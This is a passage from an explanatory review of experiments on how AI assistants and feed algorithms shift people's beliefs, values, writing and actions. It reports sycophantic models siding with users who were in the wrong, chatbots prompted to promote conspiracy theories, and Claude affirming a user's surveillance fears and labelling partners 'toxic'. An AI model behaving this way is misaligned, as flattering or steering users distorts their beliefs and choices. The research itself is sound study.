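| Participants know it will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants are told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| The chatbot must persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so disclosing the aim may have weakened the effect by a smaller amount. In the second study, with 903 people and a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. Most people still believed their theory at the end, although 23 per cent of those who started above the midpoint finished below it.

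Other studies make it unlikely that people were simply deferring to a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also worked when participants thought the AI was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to theories about events still developing.

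Many people who would welcome AI that talks people out of conspiracy theories would worry about AI that changes political views, although both persuade mainly by supplying relevant facts. The obvious difference is that most of the conspiracy theories are false. But correcting a false belief doesn't justify every method. Some conspiracies are also real, so a chatbot that argued against whatever its operator called a conspiracy theory would sometimes mislead people.

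The method is also part of the answer. In Breakey's example of rational manipulation, Anna withholds facts from Bob, and the manipulation would fail if she told him what she was doing. The conspiracy conversations still worked when participants knew the chatbot's aim, and they lost about two thirds of their effect without evidence and reasoning, so they seem more like teaching than trickery. But the political chatbots also used evidence, and their users also knew what was going on, so the method can't be the whole answer.

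I think the remaining difference is what people would find if they kept reading. A one-sided case against a false theory is a fair sample of the evidence, so someone who read for another week would mostly find more of the same, whereas someone who spent that week reading about an election would find a serious case for the other candidate. Still, we can't assume that the believers approved of being changed. Costello and colleagues asked participants whose belief fell what had persuaded them, but people can answer that question without being glad they were persuaded.

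Chatbots can also lead people to believe conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a misleading chatbot is not inherently less persuasive than an informative one. However, debunking produced large changes in belief more often than promoting conspiracies did, and later corrections undid the harm. Instructing the model to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

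That remedy suits questions of fact. Telling the chatbot in Hong Kong to be accurate would have done little to restrain it, because it could make the manager look better by mentioning pressure at work, or worse by mentioning the colleagues who missed out. Both points could be true, and the chatbot's instructions determined which one each person heard.

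## Experiments with ordinary advice, agreement and writing help

Rahman and colleagues wanted to imitate ordinary advice, in which nobody tells the assistant which side to take. They instructed three commercial models to help people think through a dilemma without recommending anything, then checked whether people's value priorities still changed.

### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

The 200 participants, all American adults, each completed three rounds. In each round they read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote their own advice, and filled in a third of Schwartz's values questionnaire. All three requests involved a conflict between personal interests and obligations to others. One resembled Ana's dilemma about a job in another city. In another, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation.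 The third came from a 23-year-old who pays half the household rent, does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability, and has just signed a tenancy agreement two hours away.

Only the second round involved AI. In it, 150 people discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The models' instructions named no values, and the models were not allowed to settle the question. On the same screen, the other 50 people read a fixed passage of about 350 words in which AI had restated the considerations already in the request.

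Participants rated seven items about personal values and ten about social values on a six-point scale. Each person's score was their average personal rating minus their average social rating. Compared with the group that read the passage, the score rose by 0.43 points after a conversation with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (effect sizes of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). A person's score would rise by 0.43 if they rated three of the seven personal items one point higher and changed nothing else. By the end of the third round, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant.

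Nearly all of the rise came from self-enhancement (achievement and power). Participants gave more weight to success without reporting much less concern for others. Because the scoring counts personal security as a social value, worry about their own safety can't explain the rise, though it could have made the rise look smaller.

The experiment compares two uses of AI, a conversation and a static text, so it does not show how AI affects people who would otherwise have thought alone or called a friend. The group that read the passage moved only slightly from its first-round scores, which suggests that the passage had little effect. But the people who chatted also spent nearly four minutes longer on the round, and their chatbots could raise points that the passage left out. Talking, extra time and new material could each have caused their scores to shift.

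Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed on a Western emphasis on personal achievement, since all three shifted people in the same direction. That is possible, but talking for ten minutes with a sensible stranger about a young man's career might also make ambition seem more important. The researchers also didn't score which side the participants' advice took, so we don't know whether the shift led anyone to tell the job-seeker to move.

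### What brief shifts could add up to

The third round took people about six minutes, so the shift faded quickly. It could still matter to someone who makes a decision before it fades. If Ana accepts the job during the chat, she will still be under contract after her priorities shift back, and a year in the job may slowly change her values, as moving to Britain changed those of Polish migrants.

How much the shifts accumulate depends on how much of each one remains when the next conversation begins. Suppose every conversation adds 0.4 points and a fraction *f* of the current shift remains at the start of the next. After many conversations, the total shift just after each one settles at 0.4/(1 − *f*). That is 0.4 points if nothing remains, 0.5 if a fifth remains, and 0.8 if half remains.

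The largest remaining shift in the experiment was 0.08 points, about a fifth of the original. But with only 50 people in each group, the margin of error is about a quarter of a point either way, so half of the original shift could have remained without the researchers detecting it. Most people's next conversation is also hours or days away, which leaves more time for the shift to fade. The formula assumes that the hundredth conversation affects someone as much as the first, but people may get used to what an assistant emphasizes. On the other hand, they may talk for longer and reveal more when the dilemma is their own. We would need an experiment with repeated conversations to find out which of these matters most.

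### When the assistant supplies the sentences

The conversations also influenced what people wrote. Participants wrote their advice themselves after the chat, in an editor that blocked pasting, but it still shared more words and ideas with their own chatbot's messages than with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. However, different participants' advice did not become measurably more alike, and neither did their rankings of values.

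People's writing does become more alike when an assistant supplies some of the text. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without help, while the others saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them with one key. Indian participants took about 53 per cent of their text from these suggestions, and Americans 42 per cent.

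The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. To find out which group's writing had changed more, the researchers compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who had none. Suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing (effect size 0.22) more than they moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing (0.12).

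A simple program that guessed each writer's country was right 91 per cent of the time for unaided texts and 84 per cent for assisted ones. For the emails, which mention no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 83 per cent to 60 per cent with assistance. Answering "India" every time would have been right for 55 per cent of the assisted emails, since 36 of the 65 people who received suggestions were Indian.

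The essays show the kind of detail that was lost. One participant writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. An assisted essay about Diwali mentioned lights, sweets, gifts and joyous gatherings, which are common to many holidays. When participants wrote about their favourite food, GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose sushi, while three of the 36 with suggestions did, but these numbers are too small to show that anyone's tastes had changed.

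The statistical tests make the rise in similarity look more certain than it is, because they treat 6,960 pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them. Some of the convergence is also mechanical, since texts partly written by the same program will resemble each other even if the writers' own styles don't change. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask participants to write unaided afterwards, so we don't know whether anyone kept the new style. They also did not ask whether participants minded the effect on their writing, which might depend on the task, since a writer could welcome help with an email to the boss but resent a blander account of Diwali.

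### Whether people follow the advice

Changes in emphasis matter more if people act on what an assistant tells them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, tested whether they do in a randomised trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 British adults, broadly representative of the population, each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The control group, about one in nine participants, discussed a hobby or interest.

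Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, 59.5 per cent said the same, though their chatbot had given advice without being instructed to.

These figures don't measure how often the chatbot changed what people did. Someone who already meant to see a physiotherapist when the chatbot suggested it would count as having followed its advice. People may also misremember, or say what they think the researchers hope to hear. The hobby group had the same reasons to please the researchers, so that alone is unlikely to explain the 16-point gap. But booking a medical appointment and trying a new board game are so different that the gap is hard to interpret.

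A comparison within the advice groups is easier to interpret. Half of these participants, chosen at random, had a chatbot that knew their personal details and their answers to earlier questions. In that half, 77.7 per cent said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6 per cent in the other half. Both halves had the same kinds of problem, so the personal information probably made people a little more willing to follow the advice. Commercial assistants that remember months of conversation have far more personal information to use.

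People did not seem more cautious when more was at stake. Even when another AI model classified the advice as high-stakes, more than 60 per cent reported following it.

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and sleep into one measure of well-being. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up, the two groups did not detectably differ, and both were roughly back where they had started. People who reported following advice had gained more well-being than people who did not, but this was just as true of hobby advice. Perhaps people with the energy to change something are more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better.

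Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether talking to one about a problem is better than having no conversation. It does show that talking about a problem had no lasting advantage over chatting about hobbies. Two to three weeks is long enough to find out whether someone made an appointment or had an awkward talk with a sister, but too short to find out whether a new career suits them or what a year of consulting an assistant would do. The researchers screened the chatbot's replies and replaced any that looked harmful. They estimate that without this filter, just under 1 per cent of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

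### Recommendations with and without reasons

People who follow advice may have weighed the reasons for it or just taken the adviser's word. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to tell these apart using everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that a stranger online would pay $300.

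In the first experiment, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o that favored either the selfish option or the generous one. The researchers told some that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read the selfish advice gave answers about 14 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read the generous advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference.

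In the third experiment, 663 people gave their own view, tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then received its recommendation to take the higher price. The chatbot gave one group sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. For another group, it only restated the facts of the dilemma. It gave the last group absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

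The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option. Adding good reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people glance at moral advice and defer to it if nothing is obviously wrong.

The experiment may understate how much reasons matter. The version without reasons still mentioned both prices, and everybody knows why someone might prefer $300 to $200, so participants could easily supply the argument themselves. When reasons contain information that people lack, removing them has a large effect, as it did in the conversations about conspiracy theories. Landes and colleagues chose the two dilemmas in their later experiments partly because advice about them had worked in the first one, so advice on other dilemmas may influence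 people less.

Still, in many everyday moral questions, as in the laptop dilemma, the person asking already knows the considerations and wants help weighing them. If a recommendation without reasons sways people about as much as one with reasons, giving users reasons will not ensure that they assess them.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy can be subtler than agreeing with a false statement. When a person writes "I think I did something wrong", a model may reply that they did what was right for them, which contradicts what they wrote but is what they hoped to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common this is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged all of these posters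 to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these conflicts and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares the responses, on seven-point scales, of people who received affirming replies and people who received non-sycophantic ones.

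| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801) | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800) | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair meant being ready to apologise, try to improve the situation, or change one's own behaviour. Neither a warm tone nor labelling the author as a human or an AI made a detectable difference to either outcome.

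In the imagined conflicts, the alternative reply agreed with the Reddit readers that the person had behaved badly. The differences between groups therefore combine the effects of affirmation and criticism, which can't be separated because every group received a reply. In the live chats, only one party to the conflict was present. Some participants may have been in the right, and for them, being less willing to apologise is not obviously harmful. The researchers also measured what participants intended to do, not whether anybody apologised.

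In an exploratory analysis in an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the affirming replies mentioned the other person in the conflict, and that person's point of view, less often than the other replies did. This suggests that an assistant might make someone surer of being right just by leaving the other person out.

Some legislators have proposed warning users about such risks. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In their experiment, 2,610 people each discussed a conflict of their own with the same sycophantic chatbot. A quarter saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third and strongest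 also said that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. The table gives the effect sizes compared with no label.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Seeing it as objective | Likelihood of using it again | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | Below 0.08 either way | Below 0.08 either way | Below 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
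| Agrees even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot less, but no banner had a statistically significant effect on either of the last two outcomes. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. This contrast is weaker for people's belief that they were right, because the effect of −0.09, which was not significant, is almost as large as the effect of −0.11, which was. A label might therefore help slightly, but affirmation had raised that belief by roughly 0.6 on this scale in the earlier live chats, so lowering it by 0.09 would undo only about a seventh of the effect.

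The banners did not make people feel less understood or cared for by the chatbot, which may be part of the reason. People may also accept that flattery works but assume it works only on others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the chatbot instead, for instance by having it present several perspectives or ask questions before it validates anyone. That would probably help people in a quarrel, but it would not make the chatbot neutral, since conversations with a thinking partner also shifted people's priorities.

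### What users' ratings miss

Companies often judge an assistant by asking users to rate it. In several of these experiments, such ratings would have been a poor measure of how much the assistant had influenced people.

Rahman and colleagues asked participants to rate the AI on seven measures, including quality, trustworthiness and likeability. Among those who had chatted with the AI, the ratings together explained 7.5 per cent of the variation in how much their priorities shifted, which could easily be due to chance. People who had only read the fixed passage rated the AI about as highly as those whose priorities had shifted.

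Rating a chatbot's advice poorly doesn't protect people from its influence either. In the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, 490 people first asked AdviceAI for help with ordinary problems, and half of them got deliberately useless answers. For example, the chatbot told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work that the office should have daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. The people who got useless answers rated the chatbot's advice 71 points lower on a 100-point scale than the others did. AdviceAI then gave both groups the same sensible-sounding advice about a moral dilemma, and they moved towards it to a similar degree.

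Ratings can favour a sycophantic chatbot even when its effects on people are worse. In the 2025 version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues, participants in the live chats rated the affirming chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that chose between the two chatbots by these ratings would have kept the one that left people surer of themselves and less willing to reconcile. If it also trained its next model on those ratings, it would create the kind of incentive to influence users that Carroll and colleagues describe.

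Asking people whether an AI system influenced them may reveal more than asking them to rate it. In Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people ranked three company shares as investments, discussed them with an AI system that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned, and then ranked them again. When the system fitted its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59 per cent changed their ranking, compared with 35 per cent otherwise. Ratings of the system's quality, correctness and trustworthiness did not detectably change, but people reported feeling more influenced. They could compare their new ranking with one they had given a few minutes earlier. Someone whose priorities have drifted over months of ordinary use has no such record and might sincerely answer that nothing has changed.

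## Field experiments on social media feeds

Most experiments with chatbots test a single conversation. Feeds have a longer record of mass use, since Twitter (now X) began ranking posts by algorithm in 2016, six years before ChatGPT appeared. Before that, users saw a *chronological* feed, which listed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Researchers can still randomly assign some users to the chronological feed and the rest to the algorithm. Twitter's staff and academic colleagues did this with about two million users and found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, as *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports.

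Field experiments can show whether a feed's ranking changes people, but click records aren't enough to determine whether the ranking reflects what those people want.

### Clicks as evidence of impulse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can misjudge what its users want from what they consume, even if it cares only about their happiness. A party host can make the same mistake by refilling a bowl of potato chips that a guest has absent-mindedly emptied, since the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

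In their model, a user scrolling through posts has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each post, the impulsive side continues to the next one with probability *p*, which the researchers call "moreishness". The considered side can end the session only when the impulsive side does not act. After each post, the considered side still wants more with probability *q*. Each post is worth *v* to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. The same time spent elsewhere would be worth *W*.

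A session therefore has a part the user wants, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average, and an overrun, which lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) posts and costs *W* for each:

average length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Users know roughly how much a visit will benefit them, and they stay away if it would leave them worse off. With *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the part of a visit that users want lasts ten posts and is worth 5 in total.

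| Moreishness (*p*) | Average session | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 posts | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 posts | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 posts | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 posts | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because the user stays away | 0 |

A platform that adjusts *p* to get the longest sessions will stop at 15 posts, where visits no longer benefit the user. If it goes any further, the user abruptly quits, and the platform can't predict this from session length. If the posts had no impulsive pull but held the user's real interest for longer (*q* = 0.93), sessions would also average 14 posts, but the benefit would be 7 instead of 1.

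Posts that make users want more aren't always bad for them, because they may also be better posts. If *v* increases by 0.4 for each unit of *p*, the benefit rises from 5 to 6 at *p* = 0.5, then falls to zero at about *p* = 0.9.

In the model, a person's considered wishes count as their real ones, which is debatable. In Friedman's example, a woman wishes she wanted to wash the dishes, but this considered wish seems less her own. The model also keeps tastes fixed, so it includes no incentive to influence them.

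### What users say about the posts they get

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest from accounts each person followed (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They showed each user both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, among other questions, whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like it.

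Overall, users liked the algorithm's picks slightly better than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political picks less, by 0.18. The political tweets it picked expressed much more anger, and the algorithm's selection made readers feel worse about the other side. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm on, so time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted, at least for political tweets.

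The researchers then built a feed from users' answers, keeping the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce among the twenty, half of which the algorithm had chosen, so a platform with millions of posts to draw on might do better. In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. That variant relies on the researchers' judgment that hostility is bad as well as on users' wishes.

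Quick judgements of tweets also differ from considered values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, measured users' values using Schwartz's list of nineteen basic values. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 715 American users of X and had a language model label the values expressed in the posts available to them. Users' rankings of the values had an average correlation of 0.30 with how often those values appeared in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with how much the algorithm amplified them. The algorithm amplified posts expressing obedience to rules, tradition and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring for others.

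The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but they also replied to posts they objected to, and X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore be shown more posts of the same kind. The evidence for this explanation is thin, since replies made up under 7 per cent of the engagement the team recorded, and the researchers say it still needs a causal test. A simpler process could also contribute. If most users rank caring highly and the algorithm demotes it for everyone, the average correlation will be low whatever each person replies to.

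### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Neither audit shows that the algorithm changed people in ways that lasted after they read a tweet. The largest experiments on lasting change took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns both platforms and had agreed that it could not block publication.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Andrew Guess and co-authors gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and spent less time. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73 per cent more time each day on Facebook than the average American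 user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. The chronological feed did not significantly change users' political attitudes, knowledge of politics or hostility to the other party.

Two companion experiments had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 people that cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 54 to 36 per cent. The cut had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Guess and co-authors removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months and found no change in political attitudes, as Princeton University (2023) reports.

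The dispute that followed was mainly about what the algorithm shows people. After the election, Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and co-authors had not taken this into account, so readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm shows less misinformation than a chronological feed. Courthouse News reports that Meta said it had been open about the changes. The study's independent observer said the changes were public but the researchers had not discussed them widely. A letter in *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), made the opposite kind of complaint about another paper from the project, arguing that its data did not show that the ranking increased political segregation.

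Bagchi's objection also weakens the finding about attitudes, because for part of the study the chronological feed was compared with an unusually cautious algorithm. The objection is less of a problem for the experiment on like-minded sources, where both groups kept Facebook's algorithm.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the Facebook experiments took something away from people who already used the platform's algorithm. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could test the effect of adding the algorithm as well as removing it, because in summer 2023 X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

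The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who had to switch and similar people who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
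| Follows a conservative account on X | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The shift in opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the table can't show whether switching it off reverses the effects of switching it on. The two columns describe different people. Those in the first had once chosen to avoid the algorithm, and they were older, better educated and used X more than the others. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a trait they did not measure, such as a desire for control, might explain some of it.

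The researchers do have evidence of one way the effect could persist. The algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organisations. Users who had it switched on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. So switching the algorithm off would not fully undo its effect on what they see. But only about four more people in a hundred followed any conservative account, so the new follows might preserve only part of the shift in opinion.

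### Turning hostility up or down

Gauthier's team compared whole feeds, which differ in many ways at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only the placement of hostile political posts. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they scrolled. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

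After three days of ordinary use, the extension spent a week pushing hostile posts down one group's feeds and adding some to another's. The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen less hostility felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues say each difference is about as large as three years of the long-term trend in Americans' feelings towards the opposing party. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true effect of reducing hostility could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. In brief surveys inside the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness when hostility was lower, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

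About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them could have been trying to give the answers the researchers wanted. Likes, reposts and time spent did not change significantly, so a company tracking only those figures would not have detected the change in its users' feelings about their opponents.

### Why the results conflict

The conflicting results are more likely due to how much politics people saw than to the length of the experiments alone, since the three-month studies found no effect and the one-week study found one. On Facebook, political content made up about 7 per cent of what the median user saw. In Piccardi's experiment it was 32 per cent at the start, and in Gauthier's it was about half. The studies define political content differently, but the gap is large enough that the same change in ranking would alter far more of what an X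 user reads about politics.

Earlier exposure probably matters too. Gauthier's null result for switching the algorithm off agrees with the Facebook studies, where the algorithm had already had years to affect participants. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture the effects of earlier use, although they found no difference between newer and longer-term users. But people can still change after earlier exposure, since Piccardi's participants already used the algorithmic feed and responded within a week.

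The choice of outcome also matters. Many of the Facebook measures recorded whether people's views had moved closer to their own side's, whereas Gauthier and colleagues recorded whether views had become more conservative. If a feed moved everyone slightly to the right, conservatives would look more partisan and liberals less so, and average partisanship might not change. This can't fully explain the different results, because Nyhan and colleagues also looked at liberals and conservatives separately and found no effect in either group. Effect size also plays a part, since the shifts in opinion on X were between 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations, close to the smallest effects the experiment on like-minded sources could rule out.

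These experiments compare users of the same platform, so they cannot detect an effect that both groups share, however long they run. If a ranking rewards anger, for example, people who want an audience may learn to write angrily, and users of the chronological feed will see their posts too. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility for their own audit.

### From ranking posts to giving advice

The conservative shift on X came from one company's algorithm in one summer, so it doesn't show which way an assistant would lean. The problem with clicks, however, applies to assistants too. Someone who sends an assistant forty messages may be absorbed in a hard problem or unable to stop chatting, and the message count is the same in both cases. One advantage of assistants is that users usually begin by saying what they want. But the participants who preferred a sycophantic chatbot show that asking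 people to rate the result doesn't fully solve the problem.

The contrast between switching on and switching off suggests that taking assistants away to study them could miss changes they have already caused. If Marta lost hers for seven weeks and her priorities stayed the same, it might still have changed them earlier, since she would keep the new job, the colleagues and the long drive to work. A study of people who had not yet started using an assistant would be more informative, but such people are becoming harder to find.

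Researchers would also need a baseline, which is harder to find for an assistant than for a feed. Piccardi's method suggests a way around this, because his team changed one feature of a commercial product without the company's help. A similar extension could, with users' consent, reorder an assistant's advice so that half of the users always read about the people affected before they read about their own careers. A survey some months later could test whether the order changed users' priorities.

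## Records of conversations and of public language

Records of ordinary use include people in distress, such as someone who asks an assistant at three in the morning whether her husband is a narcissist. Experiments usually miss such moments because volunteers tend to have time to spare and no crisis to deal with, and no researcher could ethically put someone in that position. However, researchers didn't assign the users in these records to different conditions, so the records show what people and assistants say to each other but not what effects the assistants had.

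Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for three risks, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest.

- *Distorted beliefs.* The assistant leads the person to think that the area is degraded scrubland, when in fact endangered species live there.
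- *Value judgements that are not one's own.* The person knows the facts and thinks the forest matters, but the conversation presses them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first.
- *Actions against one's values.* The person still wants to protect the forest but is short of time, so they ask the assistant to write their public comment, and it argues for something they don't believe.

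A transcript rarely reveals what someone deeply values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could have such an effect. For value judgements and actions, the rating depends largely on how much the user leaves to Claude. Someone who regularly asks Claude whether they are a good person is rated moderate, and someone who trusts only Claude's ethical guidance is rated severe, whatever guidance Claude gives.

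### How common it is

One Claude model discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as requests for help with code. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233. The system also wrote summaries of groups of similar conversations, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
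|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements not one's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against one's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8 to 10 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in 5 to 6 per cent of conversations about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent in software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use.

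Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. Because they analyzed each conversation in isolation, we can't tell whether many people have one such conversation or a smaller number have them repeatedly. The rates also may not apply to other assistants, which behave differently and attract different users.

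The severe rates are also less certain than they look. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. That agreement is respectable, but measuring rare categories requires much higher accuracy. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 1 in 1,300 rated severe, and 50 conversations are far too few to rule that out. Some errors are visible in the results. For example, on a scale for users who treat Claude as an authority, the model also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master". There were also errors in the other direction. In a separate test, the first filter discarded about 12 per cent of the moderate and severe cases. The researchers say their figures are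 not precise estimates.

In the conversations where beliefs were at risk, Claude most often simply agreed with the user. It replied "CONFIRMED", for example, to someone who thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, though the beliefs were more often about what another person thought or felt. Where value judgements were at risk, Claude typically judged people's characters, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". In the third group, it wrote whole messages for users to send to lovers and relatives, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them.

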